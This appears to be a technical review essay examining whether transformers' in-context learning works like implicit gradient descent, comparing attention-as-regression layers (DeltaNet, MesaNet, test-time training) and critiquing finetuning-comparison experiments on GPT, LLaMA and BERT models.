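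Kaneko and Baldwin tested five open-weight language models on prompts that listed eight scored responses. They measured how much each response's log-probability rose when the model saw the list, and calculated the rank correlation between these increases and the scores. The first two columns of numbers give this correlation for DROP (reading comprehension) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The third gives the average correlation between scores and attention weights. The last shows how the correlation between scores and probabilities changed after they halved the output of the attention heads most sensitive to scores.

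| Model | Probability, DROP | Probability, GSM8K | Attention | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.31 | −35% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.43 | −42% |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −31% |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | −38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.29 | −33% |

Halving the output of randomly chosen heads changed the correlation by at most 4 percent, so the selected heads do contribute to the effect.

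However, the prompts listed the responses in ascending order of score. Unless scores are tied, a response's rank by score matches its position, so a model that favours recent text would produce the same correlations. Shuffling the scores brought the correlations close to zero, but Kaneko and Baldwin don't specify whether they correlated the probabilities with the original or the shuffled scores. If they used the shuffled scores, a model that follows the displayed scores should have kept a positive correlation, so the result would count against their account. Removing the scores from the DROP prompts was a more convincing control. The average correlation fell to 0.06, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for scores written as numbers. Position can't explain that drop if the order of the responses stayed the same.

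They also compared the prompt's effect with one actual REINFORCE step on the same eight responses. The two sets of log-probability changes had a cosine similarity above 0.45 for every model and task. This agreement is only moderate, and some of it could arise even if the scores' ranking had no effect, since both the prompt and the REINFORCE step may raise the probability of most of the responses. These measurements support the claim that language models use the scores, but they don't show that the models compute a policy gradient.

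### States, actions and rewards

In Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, an agent estimates the total future reward that follows from taking an action a in a state s, with later rewards counting for less. A linear version computes the estimate as w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is now a list of features of the state and action. After the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s', the update is

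```
w_new  = w + α (target − w · φ(s, a)) φ(s, a)
target = r + γ max_a' w · φ(s', a')
```

Here α is the learning rate and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The implied training pair has φ(s, a) as its input and the target as its label. If we hold the target fixed, the update is a gradient step on squared error. But the target contains w, so the label changes after every step.

In general, the update isn't the gradient of any fixed loss. Suppose the current features are (1, 0), the new state allows only one action, with features (0, 1), and γ is 0.5. Apart from the learning rate, the change in w is

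```
(r + 0.5 w_2 − w_1,  0)
```

If this vector were minus the gradient of a loss, the zero would mean that the loss doesn't depend on w_2. The loss's slope along w_1 then couldn't depend on w_2 either, but the first entry does. So no such loss exists, except in cases such as γ = 0, where the label is just the reward. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its labels stay fixed between steps and only its predictions change.

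*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that performs one Q-learning update on a batch of transitions, with a softmax average in place of the maximum. The first layer uses softmax attention to average the features of the possible next actions, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. The lower the temperature τ, the more weight the highest-valued action gets. For two actions with values 1 and 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the average value is about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The second layer uses linear attention to compute the update, which approaches the ordinary Q-learning update as τ approaches zero.

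The prompt has to contain the current weights w and the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask selects the actions used for each transition. The output is a new weight vector, which has to go into the next prompt for another step. This setup is very different from giving a language model a record of past actions and rewards.

Mo and colleagues also trained such a transformer on 46.4 million random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. The learned matrices had the predicted structure, and the updated estimates almost always gave the same best action as Q-learning. On new tasks, the trained model earned rewards close to those of the softmax version of Q-learning. The training loss was the squared distance between the model's output and the correct Q-learning update, so the experiment shows that the network can learn to imitate Q-learning from examples of its updates.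 It does not show that training for reward would lead to Q-learning.

Under the theorem about training, gradient descent converges exponentially fast if it starts close enough to a correct solution and only the essential blocks of the matrices can change. For tasks like those in the experiments and a fixed learning rate, the worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵ at low temperatures τ, so halving the temperature multiplies that number by about 32. Low temperatures were a problem in the experiments too, where the learned attention scores were smaller than predicted.

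## Building attention layers from a chosen loss

Some researchers first choose the training pairs, a loss and an optimiser, and then build an attention layer that carries out the training. They already know the pairs and loss, so they don't have to infer them from an existing layer.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, describe the plainest version, which they call a test-time training layer. The layer reads tokens in order, and its memory consists of the weights W of a small model f. For each token x_t, it takes a gradient step on the loss

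```
ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖ f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t ‖²
```

and then outputs f(θ_Q x_t; W) with the new weights. The matrix θ_K produces the training input, θ_V the label and θ_Q the test input. They do the same jobs as W_K, W_V and W_Q in attention, so f is a dual model that the computer actually stores and trains.

A network with such layers is trained in two ways. The inner loop changes W while the layer processes a text, even when people are using the finished network. The outer loop is ordinary training on next-token prediction, and it adjusts the three θ matrices along with the rest of the network. The designers therefore choose the squared error, while the outer loop determines the labels W has to predict and the inputs it predicts them from. Even when we know the loss, we can't tell from it whether a label contains anything a reader would recognise as an answer.

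With an explicit loss, we can at least check that the layer learns. Sun and colleagues tracked the loss in a 125-million-parameter network. Each gradient step lowered the loss on the current token, though not to zero. The current weights also outperformed the starting weights by a growing margin as the text went on.

### Adding a value or correcting it

Suppose the small model is linear. Its memory is a matrix S, and the next token has key k and value v. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, relate two memory updates to two losses. The inner-product loss −v · (Sk) has gradient −v kᵀ, so a step of size β gives

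```
S  ←  S + β v kᵀ
```

With β = 1, this is linear attention, computed one token at a time. The squared error ½‖Sk − v‖² has gradient (Sk − v) kᵀ, which gives

```
S  ←  S + β (v − Sk) kᵀ
```

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. It compares v with Sk, the value the memory currently returns for that key, and adds only a fraction β of the difference. DeltaNet is a network whose layers use this rule. Each layer computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the token.

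The updates behave very differently when a key comes up again. Suppose k has length one, v is the number 2, β is 0.5 and the memory starts empty. The table gives the value that each memory returns for k:

| Times the pair has appeared | Inner-product loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.875 |

The first row is the same for both because the two losses give the same first step from zero. After that, the additive memory grows past the correct answer of 2, while the delta rule approaches it. If the fifth token has the same key but the value 0, the additive memory adds nothing and still returns 4. The delta rule moves halfway to the new value and returns 0.94.

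This matters even without exact repetition. Once a text has more tokens than a key has components, the keys can't all be perpendicular, so the values in an additive memory start to mix. The inner-product gradient also has the same size however wrong the prediction is. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why models with linear attention are worse than DeltaNet at retrieving information from their context.

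They also rewrite DeltaNet as linear attention that replaces each value v_i with β_i(v_i − Sk_i), where S is taken just before token i. These replacements are the dual model's error signals. The inner-product loss would also fit DeltaNet if these signals were its labels, but each label would then depend on all earlier tokens.

### Solving the regression at every token

The delta rule takes one step on the newest token, which can introduce errors in pairs the memory already stores. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both with the value 1, and β is 1. After the second token, the memory returns 1 for the second key but 1.24 for the first. Linear attention returns 1.6 for both. A linear memory could store both pairs exactly, using the row vector (1, 0.5). Ding and colleagues found the same weakness in causal attention, which becomes a delta rule with β = 1/‖k‖² in the limit of many layers.

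von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, remove this problem by solving the whole regression again at each token. Leaving out the factors that make old tokens count for less, their layer minimises

```
L(S) = ½ Σ_i ‖S k_i − v_i‖² + ½ λ ‖S‖²
```

over all tokens so far. This is ridge regression, except that the actual layer has a separate penalty for each component of the key. The solution is

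```
S = G (H + λI)⁻¹,    where G = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ  and  H = Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ
```

G is the memory of linear attention, and H records how the keys overlap. In the example, with a negligible penalty, the formula gives (1, 0.5). The layer doesn't need to store the old tokens, since G and H contain all the information about them needed to minimize the loss.

The output is Sq, which we can also read as linear attention with the adjusted query (H + λI)⁻¹q. The inverse acts as a preconditioner that the layer computes from each text, unlike the fixed preconditioner in a single linear attention layer trained on regression.

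Inverting a matrix for every token would be slow, so MesaNet approximates the adjusted query with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess over several rounds. With zero rounds, the layer reduces to gated linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues normally used 30 rounds. When they stopped the solver once its error was small enough, it averaged about nine rounds and the network predicted text equally well. Most of the problems that needed many rounds came from one or two heads per layer, where the number of rounds grew with the length of the text.

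Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, prove that the right preconditioner makes linear attention and DeltaNet equivalent. Both return the exact ridge solution after every token if linear attention applies the inverse of H to its query and DeltaNet applies a closely related matrix to the key it writes with. For speed, they keep only the diagonal of H, which measures how large each key component has been but ignores how the components vary together. The two layers differ again under this approximation, but they report that the diagonal version consistently improved DeltaNet and two of its gated relatives at 340 million and 1 billion parameters. They also call MesaNet's solver prone to numerical instability during training, whereas von Oswald and colleagues describe their layer as numerically stable.

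### Sorting layers by loss and optimiser

Several frameworks now classify sequence models in this way. *Test-time regression* (2025), as Tumma and colleagues summarise it, sorts layers by how much weight each key-value pair gets, what kind of function the memory is, and which algorithm fits it. The MesaNet paper has a similar scheme that includes gates. A forget gate γ multiplies the old memory by a number between 0 and 1 before the layer adds a new pair. The same update follows from a weight penalty, since one gradient step of size β on

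```
−v · (Sk) + ½ ((1 − γ)/β) ‖S‖²
```

gives S ← γS + β v kᵀ. Forgetting is therefore what a penalty on large weights does to a memory that the layer updates token by token.

Put together, the schemes give a table like this:

| Layer | Loss | How the layer reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | inner product | one step per token |
| Gated linear attention | inner product with a weight penalty | one step per token |
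| DeltaNet | squared error on the newest token | one step per token |
| MesaNet | squared error on all tokens, with a weight penalty | solves it almost exactly |
| Softmax attention | squared error weighted by similarity to the query | solves it exactly for a constant |

The first row could equally well list squared error as the loss for linear attention. Sun and colleagues prove that their layer becomes linear attention when the small model is linear, its weights start at zero, and the layer computes every gradient at those starting weights. *Test-time regression* also treats linear attention as a crude solver for least squares, while Yang and colleagues derive it from the inner-product loss. Both derivations are correct. The table therefore lists the designer's choice of loss only for layers that were designed from one, and otherwise lists a loss that someone chose to describe an existing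 layer.

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) classifies learning systems by whether they turn a task's data into weights, a compact summary, or nothing separate, and doesn't assign them a loss of this kind. In-context learning belongs to the last group, because a transformer takes in the data and the question together. The paper notes that it's hard to tell which of the transformer's activations represent the dataset and which belong to the prediction. This is easy to tell in a test-time training layer, because the dataset goes into W.

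### How the designed layers perform

Researchers usually compare such models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

The most informative comparison by Sun and colleagues changes only the optimiser. They started from a 125-million-parameter network whose layers were equivalent to linear attention, with a perplexity of 15.23. Letting the network learn the starting weights and adding normalisation and a skip connection to the small model lowered the perplexity to 14.05. They then recomputed the gradients from the current weights after every 16 tokens, instead of computing them all at the starting weights. This lowered the perplexity to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change. The pairs and the loss stayed the same, so the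 gain came from letting later error signals depend on what the small model had already learned. Further changes, including a different surrounding architecture, lowered the perplexity to 11.09.

The MesaNet experiments give a better-controlled comparison between losses. von Oswald and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the layer that mixes information between tokens. All of them saw the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with about one billion parameters. "Long-range reasoning" covers benchmarks on which a wider attention window clearly helps, "recall" means finding information stated in the prompt, and the last column gives accuracy at unscrambling words after 100 demonstrations.

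| Layer | Long-range reasoning | Recall | Unscrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet both have forget gates, so comparing them is the fairest test of the inner-product loss against squared error. Squared error did better at unscrambling and slightly better at reasoning, but no better at recall, where we would expect the clearest gain from the argument about overlapping keys. The same was true at about 400 million parameters, where the two scored 36.5 and 36.0 percent on recall. Solving the regression properly, as MesaNet does, helped more than changing the loss and taking one step. MesaNet beat both models on recall at both sizes.

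Softmax attention was still more than ten points ahead of MesaNet on recall. It also did better at translation with 50 demonstrations. At 400 million parameters, it scored 5.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 3.8 for MesaNet and 2.6 for gated linear attention. MesaNet's average perplexity was about the same as the transformer's, but it predicted tokens better than the transformer in roughly the first 500 positions of a text and worse after that.

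All the designed layers in the table compress text of any length into fixed-size matrices, which keeps the memory small but loses detail. Softmax attention keeps every key and value. When von Oswald and colleagues restricted a softmax transformer to the latest 1,024 tokens, its recall fell from 52.3 to 40.8 percent, slightly below MesaNet's. So much of softmax attention's lead seems to come from its access to older tokens. Networks that combine the two kinds of layer can benefit from both. Yang and colleagues report that DeltaNet with some softmax layers outperformed strong ordinary transformers.

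### From a designed layer to an ordinary transformer

If a layer built on squared error beats linear attention, that shows squared error is useful to build into a layer, but not that ordinary transformers already minimise it. If anything, the gains from a better solver suggest that stacks of linear attention layers weren't already solving these regressions equally well through depth.

The results make part of the account more plausible. They show that a network trained on ordinary text can make good use of layers that fit a small regression to the context, and that the network learns keys and values that make this regression useful. In-context regression can therefore help with more than prompts made of regression problems. But a softmax layer has no step that computes Sk, so we'd still have to look for such a computation across several layers of a trained transformer.

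### Three changes to softmax attention

To redesign softmax attention, Ren and Liu made three changes to the inner-product loss they had derived for it and worked out how each would alter the attention formula.

The first change adds a penalty of strength α on large weights, because the inner-product loss has no minimum. One step now multiplies the starting weights by 1 − α and leaves the demonstrations' contribution unchanged. Since the starting weights come from the question's tokens, the layer should attend relatively less to the question.

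Ren and Liu trained a single attention layer on linear regression to test this. With a positive α, the layer's final result was worse. With a negative α, which rewards large weights, the layer learned faster and ended with about the same result as unmodified attention. They admit that this is somewhat contrary to their intention, and suggest that a suitable α gives the attention matrix full rank, so that it loses less information. But the lemma they cite holds for small values of α of either sign, so it can't explain why one sign helped and the other hurt.

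The experiments also tested a different layer from the one the penalty implies. Suppose a query token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the demonstrations, and α is 0.5. According to the derivation, the 0.2 should shrink to 0.1. The tested layer instead subtracted α from the 0.2, which gives −0.3, and then rescaled all the weights to add up to one. The results therefore provide little evidence about the penalised loss. With a negative α, the tested layer increases each token's attention to itself, much like an additional skip connection, which may be why it learned faster.

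The second change passes the keys, the values or both through a small nonlinear network. The idea comes from contrastive learning, where the quality of the altered copies of the data matters a great deal. A one-layer network on the keys made training on the linear task slightly faster, and a two-layer network also improved the final result. On a task with cosine labels, transforming the values made the layer perform much worse.

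The third change introduces negative samples. For each token, it subtracts from the token's own value a fraction of the average value of the tokens with the lowest attention scores. In the dual model, only the labels change. Some attention weights can then become negative. The best setting sped up learning slightly on the linear task, but the change worsened performance on the cosine task and did not clearly improve it on a task with exponential labels.

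### The results on BERT

To try the changes on real text, Ren and Liu finetuned the encoder model BERT on four language datasets. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, STS-B how similar two sentences are, and RTE whether one sentence follows from another. Each has its own measure, scaled so that 100 is perfect. These are some of the 22 modified versions they tried:

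| Version | CoLA | MRPC | STS-B | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 56.82 | 90.24 | 88.29 | 68.23 |
| Penalty, α = −0.5 | 61.42 | 83.17 | 85.28 | 57.04 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 58.34 | 90.59 | 88.12 | 64.98 |
| Nonlinear values | 56.51 | 90.88 | 88.96 | 71.12 |
| Nonlinear keys | 58.85 | 87.74 | 88.68 | 70.40 |
| Negative samples | 58.14 | 88.97 | 88.64 | 66.79 |

The best scores were 61.42 on CoLA and 71.12 on RTE, but they came from different versions. The version that did best on CoLA lost 11 points on RTE, and the version with nonlinear values that did best on RTE was slightly below the unmodified model on CoLA. Choosing the best of 22 versions separately for each dataset would produce some gains even if every change were useless. Ren and Liu don't report repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. On CoLA, 15 of the 22 versions beat the unmodified model,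 which may have had an unlucky run.

The gain on RTE is also small in absolute terms. The improvement from 68.23 to 71.12 percent is eight more correct answers if the evaluation used the standard validation set of 277 questions, as the reported accuracies suggest.

The evidence is strongest for nonlinear keys and values, because all six versions that used only this change beat the original on both RTE and STS-B. But these versions have more parameters than the original, and there was no unmodified model of the same size for comparison. The extra parameters might have helped wherever they were added.

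None of the BERT results concern in-context learning. The model had no demonstrations in its prompt, and finetuning changed its weights. A modification could therefore improve these scores without making a transformer better at learning from a prompt.

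## Testing the claim on pretrained language models

The identity between attention and a gradient step holds even for random weights, so no experiment on a language model can refute it. We can instead test whether a model with demonstrations in its prompt behaves as if it had been finetuned on them. For this we have to specify which weights change, the loss and the number of steps. We can then finetune a copy of the model on the demonstrations, ask it the question without them, and compare it with the original model given the demonstrations in its prompt.

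### Finetuning two GPT models on their own demonstrations

Dai and colleagues made this comparison on their two GPT models with six datasets. The task in SST2, SST5 and MR is to classify the sentiment of a sentence or review. In Subj it is to decide whether a sentence is subjective, in AGNews to identify the topic of a news article, and in CB to decide whether a statement follows from a text. Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. For the finetuned copy, they took one gradient step on each demonstration, in prompt order, and changed only the matrices that compute keys and values. The loss was the ordinary next-token cross-entropy.

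They chose the demonstrations from seven random seeds and the learning rate from at least 36 values, in each case keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. The chosen learning rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2.

The two procedures had quite different effects on accuracy. Averaged over the datasets, the smaller model got 55 percent of the questions right with no demonstrations, 64 percent after finetuning and 76 percent with demonstrations in the prompt. For the larger model, the figures were 54, 67 and 76 percent. That already rules out a strict equivalence with this kind of finetuning, but the two could still be related, so Dai and colleagues also measured how similar they were:

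| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that the prompt also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

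The first measure takes the questions that the model got wrong without demonstrations but right after finetuning, and counts how many it also got right with the prompt. The second compares how finetuning and the prompt change each attention layer's output at the last token. The third compares the attention scores in the prompted model with those in the finetuned copy, ignoring attention to the demonstrations. The fourth compares attention to the demonstrations. Because the finetuned copy has no demonstrations in its input, this measure instead uses the dot products between the test token's query vector and the query vectors of the training tokens.

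The first measure is high partly because prompting with demonstrations works so well. On SST2, the larger model got 28.6 percent of the questions wrong without demonstrations and 5 percent wrong with them, so the demonstrations must have corrected at least 82.5 percent of the original errors. Even if these corrections were unrelated to those from finetuning, we'd expect a score of at least 82.5 percent, compared with the reported 96.8.

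The other similarities are weak. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, and a rank correlation of 0.2 means that the two rankings put about 60 percent of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. But in thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between unrelated vectors would be very unlikely, so the scores still need an explanation.

The LessWrong post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* suggests a simple explanation for why finetuning and demonstrations appear to change a model in similar ways. Both make the model better, while random changes usually make it worse. Two changes that improve the same model on the same task might resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever the mechanism. The post also objects that several of the "common properties" Dai and colleagues list, such as the same training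 examples in the same order, are choices they made when setting up the comparison.

It also criticises Dai and colleagues for never naming the function whose gradient the "meta-gradients" are supposed to be. This matters for the implied loss because the finetuned copy minimises cross-entropy on next tokens, whereas the identity gives an inner-product loss with value vectors as labels, or any other loss with the same gradient. Even a perfect match between the two models wouldn't establish which loss to assign to an attention layer.

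As further support, Dai and colleagues designed a new kind of attention by analogy with momentum, a technique that averages gradients over successive steps. Their version adds a decaying average of earlier value vectors to the attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. But the added term favours recent tokens, and they mention that this was already known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't depend on interpreting value vectors as gradients.

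### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the zero-shot output z has length one, and finetuning and the prompt add two vectors r and r' of length √3, perpendicular to z and to each other. Both new outputs have length two, so after rescaling, the measured changes are

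```
(z + r)/2 − z   =  (r − z)/2
(z + r')/2 − z  =  (r' − z)/2
```

Both contain −z/2, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25 even though r and r' have nothing in common. This is higher than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average score on the real model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The measure of attention scores compares the scores themselves, which mostly reflect what the model attended to before any finetuning. Deutch and colleagues therefore compared the changes in the scores instead.

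They then ran both corrected measures on untrained models. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. One version had entirely random weights. The other kept the pretrained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) and normalisation layers. Averaged over the five datasets they report for this test, the scores are:

| Model | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
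|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with pretrained embeddings | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining either made no difference to the score on attention outputs or lowered it. The pretrained model did better on attention scores, so Deutch and colleagues go too far when they say that untrained models do at least as well in general. But most of its lead over the entirely random model came from SST5, where it scored 0.31 and the random model 0.05. Without that dataset, the pretrained model averages 0.20 and the random model 0.175.

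The result also suggests that the LessWrong explanation isn't needed, since the similarity appears even where neither change reflects a learned ability. Perhaps the similarity arises because both procedures pass the same words through the same matrices. Dai and colleagues' random vectors were too weak a baseline, and with a better one, little evidence remains that GPT models finetune themselves.

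### Training each layer on its own

Finetuning also differs from a forward pass in how information travels between layers. When a model reads demonstrations in a prompt, the change in layer 5 depends only on what layers 1 to 4 have computed. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality. Finetuning doesn't have this restriction, because the gradient starts from the loss at the top of the network and passes down through every later layer before it reaches layer 5. Later layers therefore influence how earlier ones change.

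They designed a version of gradient descent that obeys it. It takes the attention output at each layer, converts it straight into a next-token prediction with the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and computes the cross-entropy. Each layer learns only from its own prediction, and no gradient passes down to the layers below. The averages over all six datasets were:

| Measure | Ordinary finetuning | Layer-by-layer version |
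|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output, rescaled | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Change in attention output | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention scores | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The new version did better on three of the four measures. It did worse on the original measure of attention scores, which penalises any method that changes the scores a lot, even in the right direction. AGNews was an exception on both corrected measures.

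These gains are difficult to interpret. Deutch and colleagues compared the layer-by-layer version with ordinary finetuning of untrained models. They did not test the layer-by-layer version on an untrained model, which might have improved just as much. The layer-by-layer version also produces much larger gradients, which they acknowledge could explain some of the improvement.

I still think layer causality is the more useful half of their paper, because it rules out ordinary finetuning with an argument about the architecture rather than noisy similarity scores. A dual model within a single attention layer automatically satisfies layer causality, since its training pairs come from the layers below.

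### Order, zeros and output distributions in LLaMA-7B

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order can't affect the result. Shen and colleagues point out that any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must respond to reordering as the prompted model does. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more than they did after finetuning on the same demonstrations, and the pattern was similar for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

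Deutch and colleagues reply that we only need to take the gradient steps one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues had tried this too, using stochastic gradient descent and Adam (two optimisers that work through the data in small batches), and the prompted model was still more sensitive to order than the finetuned one. But they finetuned for 200 passes over the eight examples and measured only every 20 passes. By then the model has fitted all the examples, so their order has little effect. They themselves observed that the sensitivity fell as training went on, so a single pass would have been a fairer comparison.

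Causal masking weakens the objection further for a dual model. Reordering the demonstrations changes the model's training pairs from the second layer on, so even a full-batch step on those pairs can give a different answer. Order sensitivity therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent on the demonstrations as a person would list them, but not on the implied pairs. However, an account that is compatible with any amount of order sensitivity doesn't predict how much we should see.

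They also argue that the weights von Oswald and colleagues chose by hand are unlike those of a pretrained model. LLaMA-7B's token vectors have 4,096 components. If an input and a label each took up that many, the hand-chosen key and query matrices would each contain 4,096 ones among 67 million entries, and the rest, more than 99.99 percent, would be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

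This objection is weaker than it sounds, because rotating all the token vectors and adjusting the matrices to compensate removes the zeros without changing what the layer computes. The construction needs inputs and labels to occupy separate directions, but those directions needn't line up with individual components. A better objection would use a property that the rotation doesn't change. The signs of the eigenvalues that O'Desky measured are one such property, and they don't fit the construction.

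Shen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions. They finetuned LLaMA-7B on one, two, four or eight demonstrations from four datasets, with a loss on the label tokens only, and looked at the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted and finetuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models did when given the demonstrations in different orders. The gap was about the same for models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

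Some of this gap may be due more to finetuning than to prompting. After finetuning on eight demonstrations, accuracy was only 42 percent on AGNews and 49 percent on SST-2, and it took 512 demonstrations to reach 69 and 75 percent. Models finetuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had little overlap with each other. If two runs of gradient descent aren't similar by this measure, we can't conclude much from a prompted model's low similarity to either of them.

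In a further test, Shen and colleagues finetuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, because von Oswald and colleagues' construction keeps the starting weights W_0 there. The gap remained. But we can't finetune the dual model this way, because its updated weights exist only for a particular prompt. Shen and colleagues say they couldn't search all possible sub-models.

So these experiments are strong evidence against implicit finetuning of the whole model, but much weaker evidence against a small regression inside an attention layer. The claim that such a regression occurs still needs its own evidence, because none of the evidence against finetuning supports it.

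### Whether the labels in the prompt matter

If the demonstrations are training data, wrong labels should reduce accuracy. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction is a sum of the labels, weighted by how similar each input is to the test input. If we draw each label at random from +1 and −1, this sum is zero on average for any test input, so a model that learned the task only from its demonstrations could only guess.

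*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested prompts whose examples had random labels. According to Dherin and colleagues' summary, this didn't lower performance dramatically, which supports the view that the prompt retrieves abilities from pretraining. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a theory consistent with this view. It assumes that the pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks and proves that a model can then efficiently identify which task a prompt calls for. It concludes that, in this setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

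We can reconcile the finding with a dual model if most of the accuracy comes from the starting weights. A language model can classify "dull plot" as negative without any demonstrations, and even randomly labelled demonstrations indicate the format and the permitted answers. But then the gradient step on the labels explains very little of what the model does.

Random labels are a poor test when the model already knows the answers. Reversed labels are better because they contradict the model's prior knowledge. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that large models could follow reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the words' usual meaning. The insensitivity to labels therefore depended partly on model size.

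Made-up labels remove the prior knowledge altogether. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the pairs into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", and the model had to classify new pairs. Its accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 200 per class. Pretraining can't have taught the model which side of the line is Baz, so the model must have used the labels in the prompt. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that swapping "foo" and "bar" changes the answer mainly through the value vectors at the label tokens.

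However, when Baz and Rud alternated strictly, the model continued the pattern regardless of the numbers. It gave the same label to every new pair, even to pairs that the prompt had shown with the other label. This happened in all ten sets of demonstrations that Confavreux and colleagues tried. Patterns with longer periods had little or no effect.

Here the labelled pairs were ordinary, balanced training data, and training on them should have improved predictions for those same pairs. The model seems to have learned instead from implied pairs in which the input was the preceding label, not the numbers, and the output was the other label. We can't assume that a prompt's visible demonstrations are the examples a model learns from, even when it clearly uses their labels.

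Surprising examples have a larger effect than predictable ones under squared error or cross-entropy, but not under an inner-product loss with fixed labels. According to *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026), Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that rare examples influence language models more than likely ones, and concluded that in-context learning involves implicit error-driven learning. This counts against a fixed-label inner-product loss for the model as a whole. But the finding doesn't locate the error signal in any particular layer, and a model could respond strongly to surprising text without computing a gradient.

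### The same data and different generalisation

Confavreux and colleagues also finetuned Llama3-8B on the same number pairs in the same order. They started again from the original model for each number of demonstrations, so finetuning and in-context learning used the same data. Accuracy on all 10,000 possible pairs was similar for the two methods and rose at a similar speed, which seems to support the finetuning account.

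The errors were different, though. With few demonstrations, the prompted model tended to give a demonstration's label to other pairs that shared a number with it (those in the same row or column). It also tended to place the boundary near the diagonal, as if the question were which number is larger, so its inferred angle was too large when the true boundary was at 30 degrees and too small when it was at 60. The finetuned model had some of the same tendencies, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker and it was more confident in its answers.

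The differences were larger inside the network. In the finetuned model, the activations (the vectors passed between layers) had collapsed by the middle layers into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. The prompted model kept distinct activations for different inputs throughout. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. The preferences for rows, columns and the diagonal also appeared in Gemma3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

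Confavreux and colleagues conclude that the prompted models infer the task using priors from pretraining and don't literally carry out gradient descent. This seems right for gradient descent on all the model's weights. They finetuned with AdamW, which is more elaborate than plain gradient descent, and they haven't tried every setting. But a difference this large would be hard to remove by adjusting the optimiser.

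A dual model fits some of these results better. We wouldn't expect it to collapse the activations, because it changes none of the transformer's weights. We might also expect the preference for rows and columns if attention gives extra weight to demonstrations that share a number with the query, since their keys would probably match it closely. The diagonal preference would have to come from something else, either the pretrained features or the starting weights.

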